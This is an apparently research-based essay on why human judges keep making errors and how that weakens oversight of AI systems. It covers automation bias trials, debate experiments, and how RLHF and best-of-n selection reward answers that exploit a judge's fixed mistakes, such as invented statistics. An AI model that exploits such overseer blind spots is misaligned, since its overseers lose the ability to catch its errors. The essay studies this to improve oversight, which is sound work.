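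Experience can also mislead people. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, from wicked ones, where it is absent or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) gives his example of a kind environment, a meteorologist's work. Kahneman and Klein retell his example of a wicked one, in which an early twentieth-century doctor often sensed that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients and made his predictions come true.

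A reviewer can work in a wicked environment without harming anyone in this way. Suppose she receives 100 flawed arguments mixed in with sound ones. She rejects 30 of the flawed arguments and accepts the other 70, along with all the sound ones. Authors appeal against rejections, so an expert checks every argument she rejects, but nobody checks the ones she accepts. All 30 rejections turn out to be right, so her record looks perfect even though she missed 70 of the 100 flawed arguments.

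More feedback of this kind won't help, because her record would look equally perfect whether she had caught 5 flaws or 95. If she also accepted 100 sound arguments, then 70 of the 170 arguments she accepted (41%) were flawed. An expert who checked 17 of those 170 at random would find about seven flawed ones. So if poor feedback is the cause, the remedy is to give people feedback on a fair sample of their judgements, including those that nobody would normally question. Planting errors for them to find can serve the same purpose.

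The same person may get good feedback on one task and poor feedback on another. Kahneman and Klein describe a review by James Shanteau that found expertise among livestock judges, chess masters and test pilots, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups. An auditor may be good at checking the money a company's customers owe it and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. A good record on one task is therefore weak evidence of skill at another, even within the same job.

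But poor feedback can't explain every persistent error. The students in California saw the outcome of every project, and many people who read that 10 cents was wrong still couldn't solve the bat-and-ball problem. Kahneman noticed something similar in himself when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt he could tell how well each new candidate would do.

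### Ignoring the evidence that matters

People may ignore the evidence that would reveal their mistake, even when they have it. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) argues that this happens because people attend to what seems relevant given their beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, the most useful evidence may look irrelevant.

In one of their examples, a man sometimes takes a medicine for his colds. Suppose he is sure that he recovers quickly from only 20% of colds without it, but doesn't know how often he recovers quickly with it. In fact, the medicine does nothing, and he recovers quickly from half his colds either way. He keeps track of the colds he treats, to find out whether the medicine is worth buying. He ignores the others because he thinks he already knows how often he recovers quickly from them. He learns that he recovers quickly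 from 50% of treated colds, and wrongly concludes that the medicine has raised the figure by 30 percentage points.

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call an error attentionally stable if the evidence a person notices never becomes overwhelmingly more probable under the correct theory than under the person's own. In slightly simplified form, the person will eventually discover the error if

P(nₜ | π) ÷ P(nₜ | λ) → 0 as t increases,

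where nₜ is everything the person has noticed by time t, π is the person's theory and λ is the correct theory. If the ratio stays above some positive number, the error is stable.

The treated colds never lower the ratio towards zero, because the man's theory allows for a 50% chance of quick recovery with the medicine, but the untreated colds would. If he noticed 20 untreated colds and recovered quickly from ten, the ratio for that evidence would be (0.2 ÷ 0.5)¹⁰ × (0.8 ÷ 0.5)¹⁰, or about 0.012. The evidence would therefore be about 87 times less probable under his theory than under the correct one.

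The theory implies that people are more likely to discover a mistake if they are unsure of their beliefs. Suppose the man thought his chance of recovering quickly without medicine was either 12.5% or 25%. To find out which, he would have to keep track of his untreated colds, and he would discover that both figures were far too low. The theory also implies that people are less likely to notice something they have left out than something false they have added. Someone who doesn't know that antibiotics work on only some infections may never think to compare infections. But someone who hopes that an oil will make them look ten years younger will probably watch for the change and notice that it doesn't happen.

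Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues take a real example from the economist Steven Levitt, who studied a bagel seller trained in economics at MIT. The seller produced sensible quantities but consistently charged the wrong prices, a mistake Levitt found in the seller's own data. They suggest that the seller's profits were about what he expected at the prices he charged, so he had no reason to look for evidence about other prices.

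The theory also implies that feedback can make an error harder to discover. Suppose a new employee takes advice from several colleagues without realising that they discuss it with one another first. If she always finds out whether the advice was good, she can assess each colleague separately and has no reason to compare them. If she often doesn't find out, she has to judge each colleague's advice against the others', and she will notice that they are repeating one another.

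The base-rate experiment fits this theory, since the students who didn't know the figures had more reason to study the results and learned more from them. But researchers can explain almost any failure to learn this way if they wait until after the failure to decide what the person mistakenly believed. Better evidence would come from experiments that measure people's beliefs first and use them to predict what people will overlook.

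Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues think that describing the correct theory may have little effect, because people may see no reason to pay attention to it. They recommend choosing evidence that seems relevant to someone who holds the mistaken belief. For instance, a doctor could offer the man a small prize for correctly guessing how many of his next ten untreated colds will clear up quickly. The man would then have a reason to count them.

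### When the right explanation never comes to mind

Even someone who studies all the evidence can go wrong if they never consider the correct explanation. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) models people who update their beliefs correctly but consider only a fixed set of theories, all of which may be wrong. These people come to believe whichever theory fits the evidence best and act on it, and their actions may affect the evidence they see next.

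In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, a person takes the best actions given their beliefs, and those beliefs fit the results of their actions at least as well as any other theory they consider. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if people's behaviour settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium. People in this equilibrium have no reason to change their beliefs, however wrong those beliefs are.

In one of their examples, an instructor watches a student perform, offers praise or criticism, and then watches the student perform again. Each performance is a matter of luck, and nothing the instructor says affects the next one. An unusually good performance will probably be followed by a worse one, and an unusually bad performance by a better one, because the same luck is unlikely to repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The instructor doesn't consider it, and assumes that, apart from chance,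 any change is due to what she said.

Suppose a teacher praises every above-average performance and criticises every below-average one. If performances follow a bell curve, those she praises are about 0.8 of a standard deviation above average, and those she criticises are about 0.8 below. The next performance is average in both cases. So she concludes that praise makes students worse by 0.8 of a standard deviation and criticism makes them better by the same amount.

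Watching more students will make her more certain. It will also make her harsher, because she will start criticising some good performances in the hope of improving the next one. In the model, she holds back only because saying things that are plainly untrue damages her reputation. The less she cares about her reputation, the more good performances she criticises.

The instructor needs a new idea rather than more data. If she considered that a good performance might not carry over to the next one, the results she already had would lead her to the right answer. Short lessons on the law of large numbers may have worked so well partly because they drew people's attention to luck, which the instructor has overlooked.

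In reality, people don't keep to a fixed set of theories. A colleague might tell the instructor about regression to the mean, or she might notice that her students' performances change in the same way when she says nothing. Esponda and Pouzo's result applies when neither happens.

### Answers that come too easily

Other errors may come from the way people think. Many psychologists distinguish two kinds of mental process. System 1 is automatic and almost effortless, like noticing that a friend sounds tired. System 2 is slow and deliberate, like multiplying 17 by 24. People can use System 2 to check System 1's answers, but they often don't. Kahneman and Klein point out that a wrong intuition feels no different from a right one. About half the students at universities such as MIT, Princeton and Harvard got the bat-and-ball problem wrong, although the answer is easy to check.

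A warning or a reward should help people who merely fail to check their answers, as both did to some extent with the bat-and-ball problem. But careful thought helps less when the information people are thinking about is already biased. Kahneman and Klein give an example in which one group considers whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another does the same for $30,000. Both groups then estimate the average price. Kahneman and Klein would expect the first group's estimate to be about $35,000 higher, because the larger figure makes people think of Mercedes and Audis, while the smaller one is more likely to make them think of Volkswagens.

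People may average the prices of those cars carefully and still get a biased answer, because they are averaging the wrong cars. Telling them to think harder would probably do little, but asking them all to list both cheap and expensive cars first might help. Similarly, asking philosophers to reflect didn't reduce the effects of order and wording, perhaps because they reflected on whatever the earlier case or the wording had brought to mind.

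Johnson-Laird and Savary explain illusory inferences with the theory of mental models, which predicts a similar difficulty. People leave out the false cases, and thinking longer about the same situations won't supply them. Telling people to work through those cases should help more, as it did on the problems about beads.

People may also answer an easier question than the one they were asked. Kahneman and Klein ask readers to guess the final university grades of Julie, who could read fluently at age four. Most people guess grades about as impressive as her early reading, even though early reading predicts university grades only weakly. Suppose her reading was two standard deviations above average, and the correlation between early reading and grades is 0.3. The best estimate multiplies the two, which puts her grades only 0.6 of a standard deviation above average. Extra thinking time would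 help people who know this rule, but others would have to learn it first.

### Are these errors like optical illusions?

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails. The lines still look unequal after you have measured them. If biases work like this illusion, people who have been taught about a bias would still feel inclined to make the error.

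But people who have measured the lines will correctly say that they are equal, even though the lines still look unequal. When someone is judging an argument, only the verdict matters, not the first impression. Training may even change the first impression, as Boissin and colleagues argue for the bat-and-ball problem.

In other ways, the comparison with illusions is too optimistic. People usually know when they are looking at an optical illusion, and they can check it with a ruler. A judge reading an argument may have no comparable way to check it, and may not realise that a check is needed.

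People don't always use the rules they know. In 1969, Tversky and Kahneman asked experienced researchers, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many participants various studies would need. The researchers certainly knew the relevant rules, but they relied on intuition and gave poor answers. Tversky and Kahneman recommended that researchers calculate the number instead of trusting their intuition. A researcher can follow that advice without their intuition ever improving, just as someone can measure the lines in an optical illusion and still see them as unequal.

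### Influences that people can't see or undo

Sometimes people know that a bias exists and want to avoid it but still fail. In 1994, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke called this problem mental contamination. It occurs when an unconscious or uncontrollable mental process leads someone to a judgement they don't want to make. They argued that people can correct such a judgement only if they know about the influence, want to correct for it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to adjust it.

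The size of the influence is especially hard to know. Suppose an examiner gives neatly written essays an average of five marks too many. If she suspects this and takes off two marks, neat writers still gain three, and if she takes off ten, they lose five. Thinking harder about her own motives is unlikely to reveal the right number. Wilson and Dunn argue in *Self-Knowledge* that much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness, including processes involved in perception and attitudes.

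Warnings have had mixed results, as you would expect if people have to guess how much to adjust. Bet On It's *Overcoming Bias* quotes Wilson and Brekke's survey of experiments in which researchers warned people about a possible bias. In some experiments the warning removed the bias. In others, people corrected too little, too much or not at all.

Some people don't accept that there is anything to correct. Kahneman and Klein report that people who have been influenced by an anchor confidently deny it. Others know about the influence and still can't remove it, as Wistrich and colleagues found when they asked court judges to ignore inadmissible information.

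If contamination is the problem, a measurement should be more useful than a warning. A colleague could give the examiner handwritten and typed copies of similar essays and compare the marks to see how much handwriting affects them. Typing out all the essays before she marks them would work better still, because there would be no effect of handwriting for her to correct. But this wouldn't train her, so she would be just as biased the next time she saw a handwritten essay.

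People are less likely to accept such help if they think they don't need it. In 2002, Emily Pronin and colleagues described the bias blind spot, the tendency to see less bias in oneself than in others. Pronin argues that people look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts, where they find no sign of it, but look for it in others by observing what they do. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported that people with greater cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's.

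Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on attention. In their example, a man thinks he completes 90% of his tasks when he works in the afternoon and 10% when he works in the morning. He is so sure of this that he doesn't keep count. A coworker believes the same two figures but isn't sure which applies to the morning and which to the afternoon, so she watches him to find out. She discovers that even in the afternoon he completes only 20% of his tasks.

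The two explanations suggest different training. If Pronin is right, teaching people that they can't detect their own biases by introspection should help. If attention is the problem, people need a reason to keep track of their own judgements. For example, an employer could ask the man to work out the best time of day for a meeting, and he might discover how little he was getting done.

### Could an error be impossible to remove?

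These explanations show why some corrections would fail, and they usually suggest others that might succeed. None of them shows that an error is impossible to remove.

Philip Tetlock followed political experts for fifteen years and found that their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that historical events are too complex for anyone to predict so far ahead. That complexity limits how accurate forecasts can be, but it doesn't prevent people from correcting a systematic error. Anyone can learn to say that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, even though the result of a toss can't be predicted. Similarly, experts who can't foresee distant events could still learn to be less confident about them.

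Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues come closer to proving that some errors are permanent. They show that certain errors can survive no matter how large the rewards for being right, provided the situation stays the same from one round to the next. For example, someone who is certain of a false belief may never see a reason to examine the evidence against it, so larger rewards and longer experience may both fail to correct the error. But their result doesn't cover what happens when somebody else gives the person a reason for doubt. Esponda and Pouzo's result is similarly limited, because it assumes that nobody introduces a new theory.

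An error can also have several causes, so a correction may fail because it deals with only one of them. Suppose an expert starts checking the arguments that the reviewer accepts and tells her which flaws she missed. If she blames tiredness, she may never look for a pattern. If she does look, she may not find one because it hasn't occurred to her that an argument can be bad when its conclusion is true. Even if someone explains this, she may still forget to check arguments whose conclusions she agrees with.

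To make a good case that a person's error was permanent, researchers would have to give her fair feedback, a reason to study it, an explanation of what she was missing and enough practice to remember it. If she still accepted the same bad arguments after all that, they could reasonably stop relying on training, though someone might still find a better way to train her.

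## Where do people go wrong when they judge AI systems?

People who check an AI system's work have often already seen its answer, and they usually know that the system is right most of the time. This knowledge is useful, but it can keep them from noticing a wrong answer. They may show confirmation bias, which here means favouring evidence that the system is right, or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

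### Checking answers that are usually right

Some of the researchers who assembled the FindTheFlaws collection also tested how well non-experts check a model's answers. For *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each judged 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, and each had two possible answers.

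Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and estimated again. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI systems, and estimated once more. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%.

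Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer, but these didn't improve their accuracy. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave.

People could score 74% without accepting all of GPT-4's answers. Someone who kept 90% of its right answers and caught 26% of its wrong ones would also get that score. The paper reports people's confidence, but not their accuracy, separately for GPT-4's right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show how many mistakes they caught.

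Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them tell the two apart a little. Participants' notes suggest it didn't help more because several of them took the absence of contradicting evidence as a sign that GPT-4 was right. One wrote that they "saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer", although Option B was correct.

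It can be reasonable to become more confident in an answer after checking it and finding nothing wrong. Suppose a model gives 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and research exposes 10 of the wrong ones without casting doubt on any of the right ones. Of the 90 answers that survive, 75 are right, so a careful judge should be 83% confident in each, including the 15 that are wrong. But the judge's confidence in the 10 exposed answers drops to zero, so average confidence across all 25 wrong answers falls from 75% to 50%. Research should, on average, make a judge who weighs evidence correctly less confident in wrong answers. In the experiment, research made people more confident in wrong answers, which suggests that they gave too much weight to finding nothing.

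The guidelines may have failed partly because they were poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The figure was 55% for those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. In the first of two waves of participants, people with guidelines did slightly worse than people without them (72% against 74%), but the second wave showed no such difference.

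Recchia and colleagues say their results are only weak evidence against scalable oversight in general. They tested simple methods on questions with two possible answers, and none of their participants took part in a multi-turn debate. They also think the bias might be weaker with expert judges or easier material.

### Does it help to question the model?

An earlier experiment had seemed more encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. They suggested that people succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

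Recchia and colleagues analysed the transcripts and found a simpler explanation for part of the result. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

This strategy can beat both the person and the model without any skill at checking. Suppose someone knows 40% of the answers on a test with four options per question and guesses the rest, scoring 55%. If a model is right 65% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the ones they don't, the person can answer what they know, accept the model's answer to everything else, and score 79%. But they catch the model's mistakes only on questions they could have answered without it. Once the model correctly answers every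 question the person knows, the strategy scores no higher than the model alone.

The transcripts don't prove that questioning the model was useless, because harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. On a second test, about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed, conversation length made no clear difference. People couldn't have known those answers beforehand, so the simple strategy wouldn't have helped.

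Recchia and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment, in which 192 people talked to a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 before answering questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who consulted it were right only 69% of the time. People who also read short arguments for both answers scored 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the model's score.

These losses seem to be common. The paper describes how Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, while people creating content tended to gain from the AI's help.

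People who work with an AI assistant can trust it too much or too little, and a good average score can hide both mistakes. Bridgers (2024) explains how to tell them apart in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on Google DeepMind research into AI help for fact-checkers. Fact-checkers trust the assistant too much if its wrong advice makes them do worse than they would have alone, and too little if they still make mistakes when its advice is right.

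### Can training remove automation bias?

Psychologists began studying automation bias in people who supervised machines such as autopilots and industrial alarms long before chatbots existed. They distinguish errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine didn't raise an alarm, from errors of commission, in which someone follows the machine's wrong advice.

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". No set of experiments could have established this for all possible training. One of Manzey's own experiments suggests that some training works, but only against the kind of failure people have practised on.

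Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should check it. Half of them trained with an aid that missed two faults out of ten, and the researchers gave them feedback on which faults they had caught. The other half trained with an aid that made no mistakes.

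In the test that followed, the aid worked perfectly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. 80% of the students who had only heard that it might fail also missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. When the aid missed another fault a little later, everyone had experienced at least one failure, and the two groups did about equally well, with 22% and 18% missing the fault. The warning alone left most students unprepared, but they seem to have learned to watch for missed alarms after a single failure.

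They didn't become more careful about the aid's advice. When it gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which students experienced wrong diagnoses. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system more closely when no alarm was sounding.

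The experiment had results from only 23 people, so the percentages are rough. But if the pattern holds, trainees need to experience each kind of failure they will have to catch. This may be practical for an alarm that can fail in two ways, but a chatbot can invent a source, misread a question, leave out an exception or miscalculate, and a trainer may not think of every possibility.

Telling people to check more might not be enough either. Most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped some of the relevant readings, but about a fifth had looked at every reading needed to prove it wrong.

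### Doctors who have learned about AI

More recent trials have tested doctors who already had some training in using AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each then diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

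| | Recommendations without errors | Errors in three of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The second row averages over all six patients, so it understates the effect of a wrong recommendation. If physicians in the second group did as well as the others on the three patients with sound recommendations, they must have been right about 62% of the time on the three with flawed ones. The flawed recommendations had this effect even though using the AI was optional. About 70% of the participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

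However, the trial had no group working without AI. The physicians who did better received correct advice, while the others received wrong advice for half their patients, so some of the difference may come from the lack of correct advice rather than harm from wrong advice. To measure that harm, the researchers would have needed to know how well physicians diagnosed the same patients without AI.

The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) also gave all their participants, 185 medical students, the same lecture on the abilities and limits of AI. The students then diagnosed a case, consulted a chatbot and revised their answers. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both of these groups said the chatbot had influenced them more than students whose accuracy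 stayed the same said it had. The students seem to have noticed the chatbot's influence without being able to tell whether it improved their answers.

So these studies measure errors that remain after training, but not how much the training helped. A better trial would randomly assign some doctors to the course and then give all the doctors the same mixture of correct and incorrect advice. It would also need to count how often they rejected correct advice, in case the course had only made them more suspicious of all advice.

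### Citations, wording and warnings

People who can't check an answer directly may judge whether to trust it by cues such as its length, fluency, confidence and citations. NEJM Clinician calls the danger of plausible-sounding errors a "fluency trap". The trial in Pakistan compared wrong advice with right advice, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from fluent wording. To measure that, researchers would need to test polished and clumsy versions of the same wrong advice.

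In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with help from a language model, and their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. A supporting citation made them more likely to accept the model's advice, whether or not the advice was right.

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
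| Resisted incorrect advice | 92% | 35% |

Reading the cited source is a sensible way to check an answer. But the physicians here resisted wrong answers much less often when the source seemed to support them. The physicians themselves rated whether each source supported the answer, so some of the association may run the other way, because a physician who already found the advice convincing may have read the source generously.

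The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when corrections took extra work, and people who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer of them. A simple remedy for the first problem is to make rejecting a suggestion as easy as accepting it.

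*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, found automation bias at a rate of about 7%. The bias was no more frequent under time pressure, though there may have been too few cases to detect a difference. Wrong suggestions did seem to distort people's judgements more when time was short. Automation bias varies a great deal with the task, and the rate in this study was low.

General warnings did little for the engineering students, but a warning about a specific answer can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians who had training in AI diagnosed six patients with optional help from ChatGPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation,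 based on ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points.

The light could work only because other models detected the errors. Researchers had inserted those errors deliberately, and the errors may have been easier to spot than the ones models make on their own. If several models make the same mistake about a disease, the light will be green even though the physician needs a warning. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the light together, so it can't show which of them helped.

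### People judging debates

In these experiments, people heard mainly from one system. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to point out that system's mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier tests of debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, then describe a large one of their own. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and found that judges reached better verdicts with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that debates between AI systems also helped in this setting, and that optimising the debaters for persuasiveness improved the results.

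Hiding the text from the judge gives debate an advantage it may not have elsewhere. A judge who can't read a story learns something from almost any truthful debater who has read it. A judge who has the facts but doesn't understand them, or who already holds a firm opinion, is harder to help.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman and colleagues, tested how well people with firm mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, but people still got about 30% of their judgements wrong. Those with mainstream beliefs improved most, by 15.2%. Sceptical judges probably had more to correct, because mainstream beliefs are more likely to match the correct answers, yet debate seems to have helped them less.

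Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. One pair concerned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned them, and the false one was that it had paid for exploratory research and then lost interest. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft have never existed will naturally prefer the false statement.

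Each person chose a statement, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, argued for three turns each. The researchers limited each turn to 100 words to hold people's attention, which also made it harder for either side to win just by writing more. Another group questioned a single consultant instead of reading a debate. The study involved 507 people, including some who discussed their verdicts with others.

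| How people judged | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, after a debate | 41% | 58% |
| Alone, after a debate on a related question | 51% | 58% |
| Alone, after questioning a consultant | 51% | 49% |
| By majority vote, after a debate | 43% | 63% |
| By a vote weighted by confidence, after a debate | 46% | 65% |

The improvements in the first row and the last two rows were statistically significant. People learned something from the debates, but after reading one they still chose the wrong statement 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Before the debate, they had chosen correctly less than half the time, probably because the researchers had made the false statements plausible. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for the debate and 80 for the consultant. With groups that small, the difference between the final scores, 58% for the debate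 and 49% for the consultant, could easily be due to chance, although only the debate group clearly improved on its earlier answers.

The consultant was also easy for debate to beat. The researchers had it argue for the false statement half the time, so people who always believed it would score 50%. In the experiment on law, surgery and Lojban, people who always believed GPT-4 would have scored 75%, because it gave its best answer. Recchia and colleagues write that they know of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges beat a leading model that could choose its own answer.

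The debate experiment contains a rough version of that comparison. When Carro and colleagues gave the same pairs of statements to two other models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, both were right about 85% of the time before reading any debate. A person who accepted either model's answer would have made far fewer mistakes than the people who judged debates. These debates therefore gave people less information than direct answers from an honest model could have. Debate can still be useful, because it is meant for cases where nobody can assume that the model is telling the truth.

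Some questions may also have been less clear-cut than the scores suggest. The researchers wrote the statements using reliable sources but didn't ask specialists to verify them. One of the general claims they counted as true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ.

### Differences between questions, beliefs and judges

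A good average would be misleading if people tended to get the same questions wrong. The experiment with GPT-4 shows signs of this. In the statistical model that Recchia and colleagues fitted to people's estimates, questions varied about three times as much as people did (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 in log odds), so the question mattered much more than who was answering it. The paper combines accuracy across subject areas, so it doesn't show whether the hard questions came mainly from law, surgery or Lojban.

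The votes in the debate experiment are also consistent with shared errors. Across the groups that judged the debated question, people were individually right 61% of the time after reading a debate. If three such people erred independently and every question was equally hard, a majority vote would be right about 67% of the time. The actual votes were right 63% of the time, only slightly more often than individuals. There were too few votes to rule out chance, but people who had all read the same persuasive argument could easily make the same mistake.

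Discussion didn't help either. One set of participants talked in small groups after reading the debate, and their accuracy went from 63% before the discussion to 62% after.

Giving more weight to confident judges looks somewhat better. When the researchers counted only verdicts from people who were at least 75% confident after a debate, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. With a threshold of 85%, accuracy was only 75%, and about a quarter of the verdicts remained.

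The evidence on prior beliefs is mixed. Carro and colleagues report that debate changed far more beliefs from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but in the COVID-19 study, people with mainstream beliefs gained most. One possible explanation is that people probably felt more strongly about COVID-19. People who were less confident before the debate gained about four percentage points more than confident ones, which would fit this explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

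Neither of the two 2026 studies shows whether judges improve with practice. Each person in the debate experiment judged only one debate. The freelancers judged 48 questions each, but the paper compares groups, and stages within a question, not early questions with later ones. An experiment could borrow from the training on the simulated spacecraft. People would judge a series of debates in which the dishonest side used one kind of bad argument, and after each verdict they would be told what they had missed. The informative test would be how well they then judged debates in which the dishonest side used a kind of argument they had never seen.

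## What happens when an AI is trained to satisfy a judge with fixed errors?

A physician who accepts a chatbot's wrong diagnosis makes a mistake about one patient. If developers train the chatbot on such judgements, the mistake also changes its later answers. The amount of harm depends largely on whether judges keep making the same mistake.

### How a verdict changes the system

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, people rate some of the system's answers. The developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate those ratings, because paying people to rate every answer would cost too much. Finally, the system produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model learns the raters' errors and may introduce others.

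*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version of the last step, in which the system answers the same question several times. Training adjusts each answer's probability according to its score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the first two become more likely and the other two less likely. If all four score 1, none is above average and training changes nothing. The correct answer is not part of this calculation, so it can affect training only through the scores.

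### Why random errors do less damage

Suppose a judge approves 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the mistakes are random. If a fraction p of a system's answers are right, the judge approves a fraction 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p of them all. The system gets more approval the more often it is right, so training still pushes it towards right answers, though more slowly than it would with a perfect judge.

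Suppose another judge is always right, except that it approves every answer that cites an invented statistic. A system that invents a statistic every time gets as much approval as one that is always right. If inventing statistics is easier than finding right answers, training may well produce a system that invents them. The judge could still seem very accurate at the start of training, when the system might invent statistics in only one answer in a thousand.

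This difference explains much of a dispute about how dangerous flawed ratings are. Optimists point out that a neural network can learn to recognise handwritten digits even with twenty random labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is slightly more common than any particular wrong label. Twenty random labels spread evenly over ten digits give each digit two, and the one correct label gives the right digit a third, making it the most common.

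Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argues that human raters' errors are regular and predictable rather than random. A system that gets very good at predicting ratings will also learn to predict the mistakes in them. If all twenty faulty labels for a seven were "one", the network would learn to label it a one. The results with digits therefore support optimism only about random error. In the hammer version of the bat-and-ball problem, about nine in ten wrong answers were the same, which is much closer to the regular error Yudkowsky describes.

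### Picking the judge's favourite of many answers

A simple way to use a judge is to have the system write several answers and keep the one the judge likes best. Suppose the judge always prefers a certain kind of wrong answer to a right one, a share q of the system's answers are of that kind, and the rest are right. If the system writes n answers, the judge picks a wrong one whenever at least one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

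| Answers to choose from | Wrong pick if 1% are tempting | Wrong pick if 5% are tempting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 4 | 4% | 19% |
| 16 | 15% | 56% |
| 64 | 47% | 96% |
| 256 | 92% | Almost 100% |

This judge is wrong about only one answer in a hundred, but it does far more harm than good, because picking one of the 64 answers at random would give a wrong answer only 1% of the time. A panel of judges wouldn't help if its members shared the preference.

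The formula assumes that the answers are independent and that each has the same chance of being tempting but wrong. Real answers to the same question tend to resemble one another. Suppose the system gives tempting wrong answers half the time on 2% of questions and never on the rest. Such answers still make up 1% of the total, but picking the judge's favourite of 64 answers now produces a wrong answer on only about 2% of questions.

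Training can go further than selection because it changes which answers the system produces. If developers trained the system to reproduce the judge's picks exactly, and the answers were independent, the tempting kind would rise from 1% of answers to 47% after one round of picking from 64, and to almost 100% after a second.

### Models that became more convincing but not more correct

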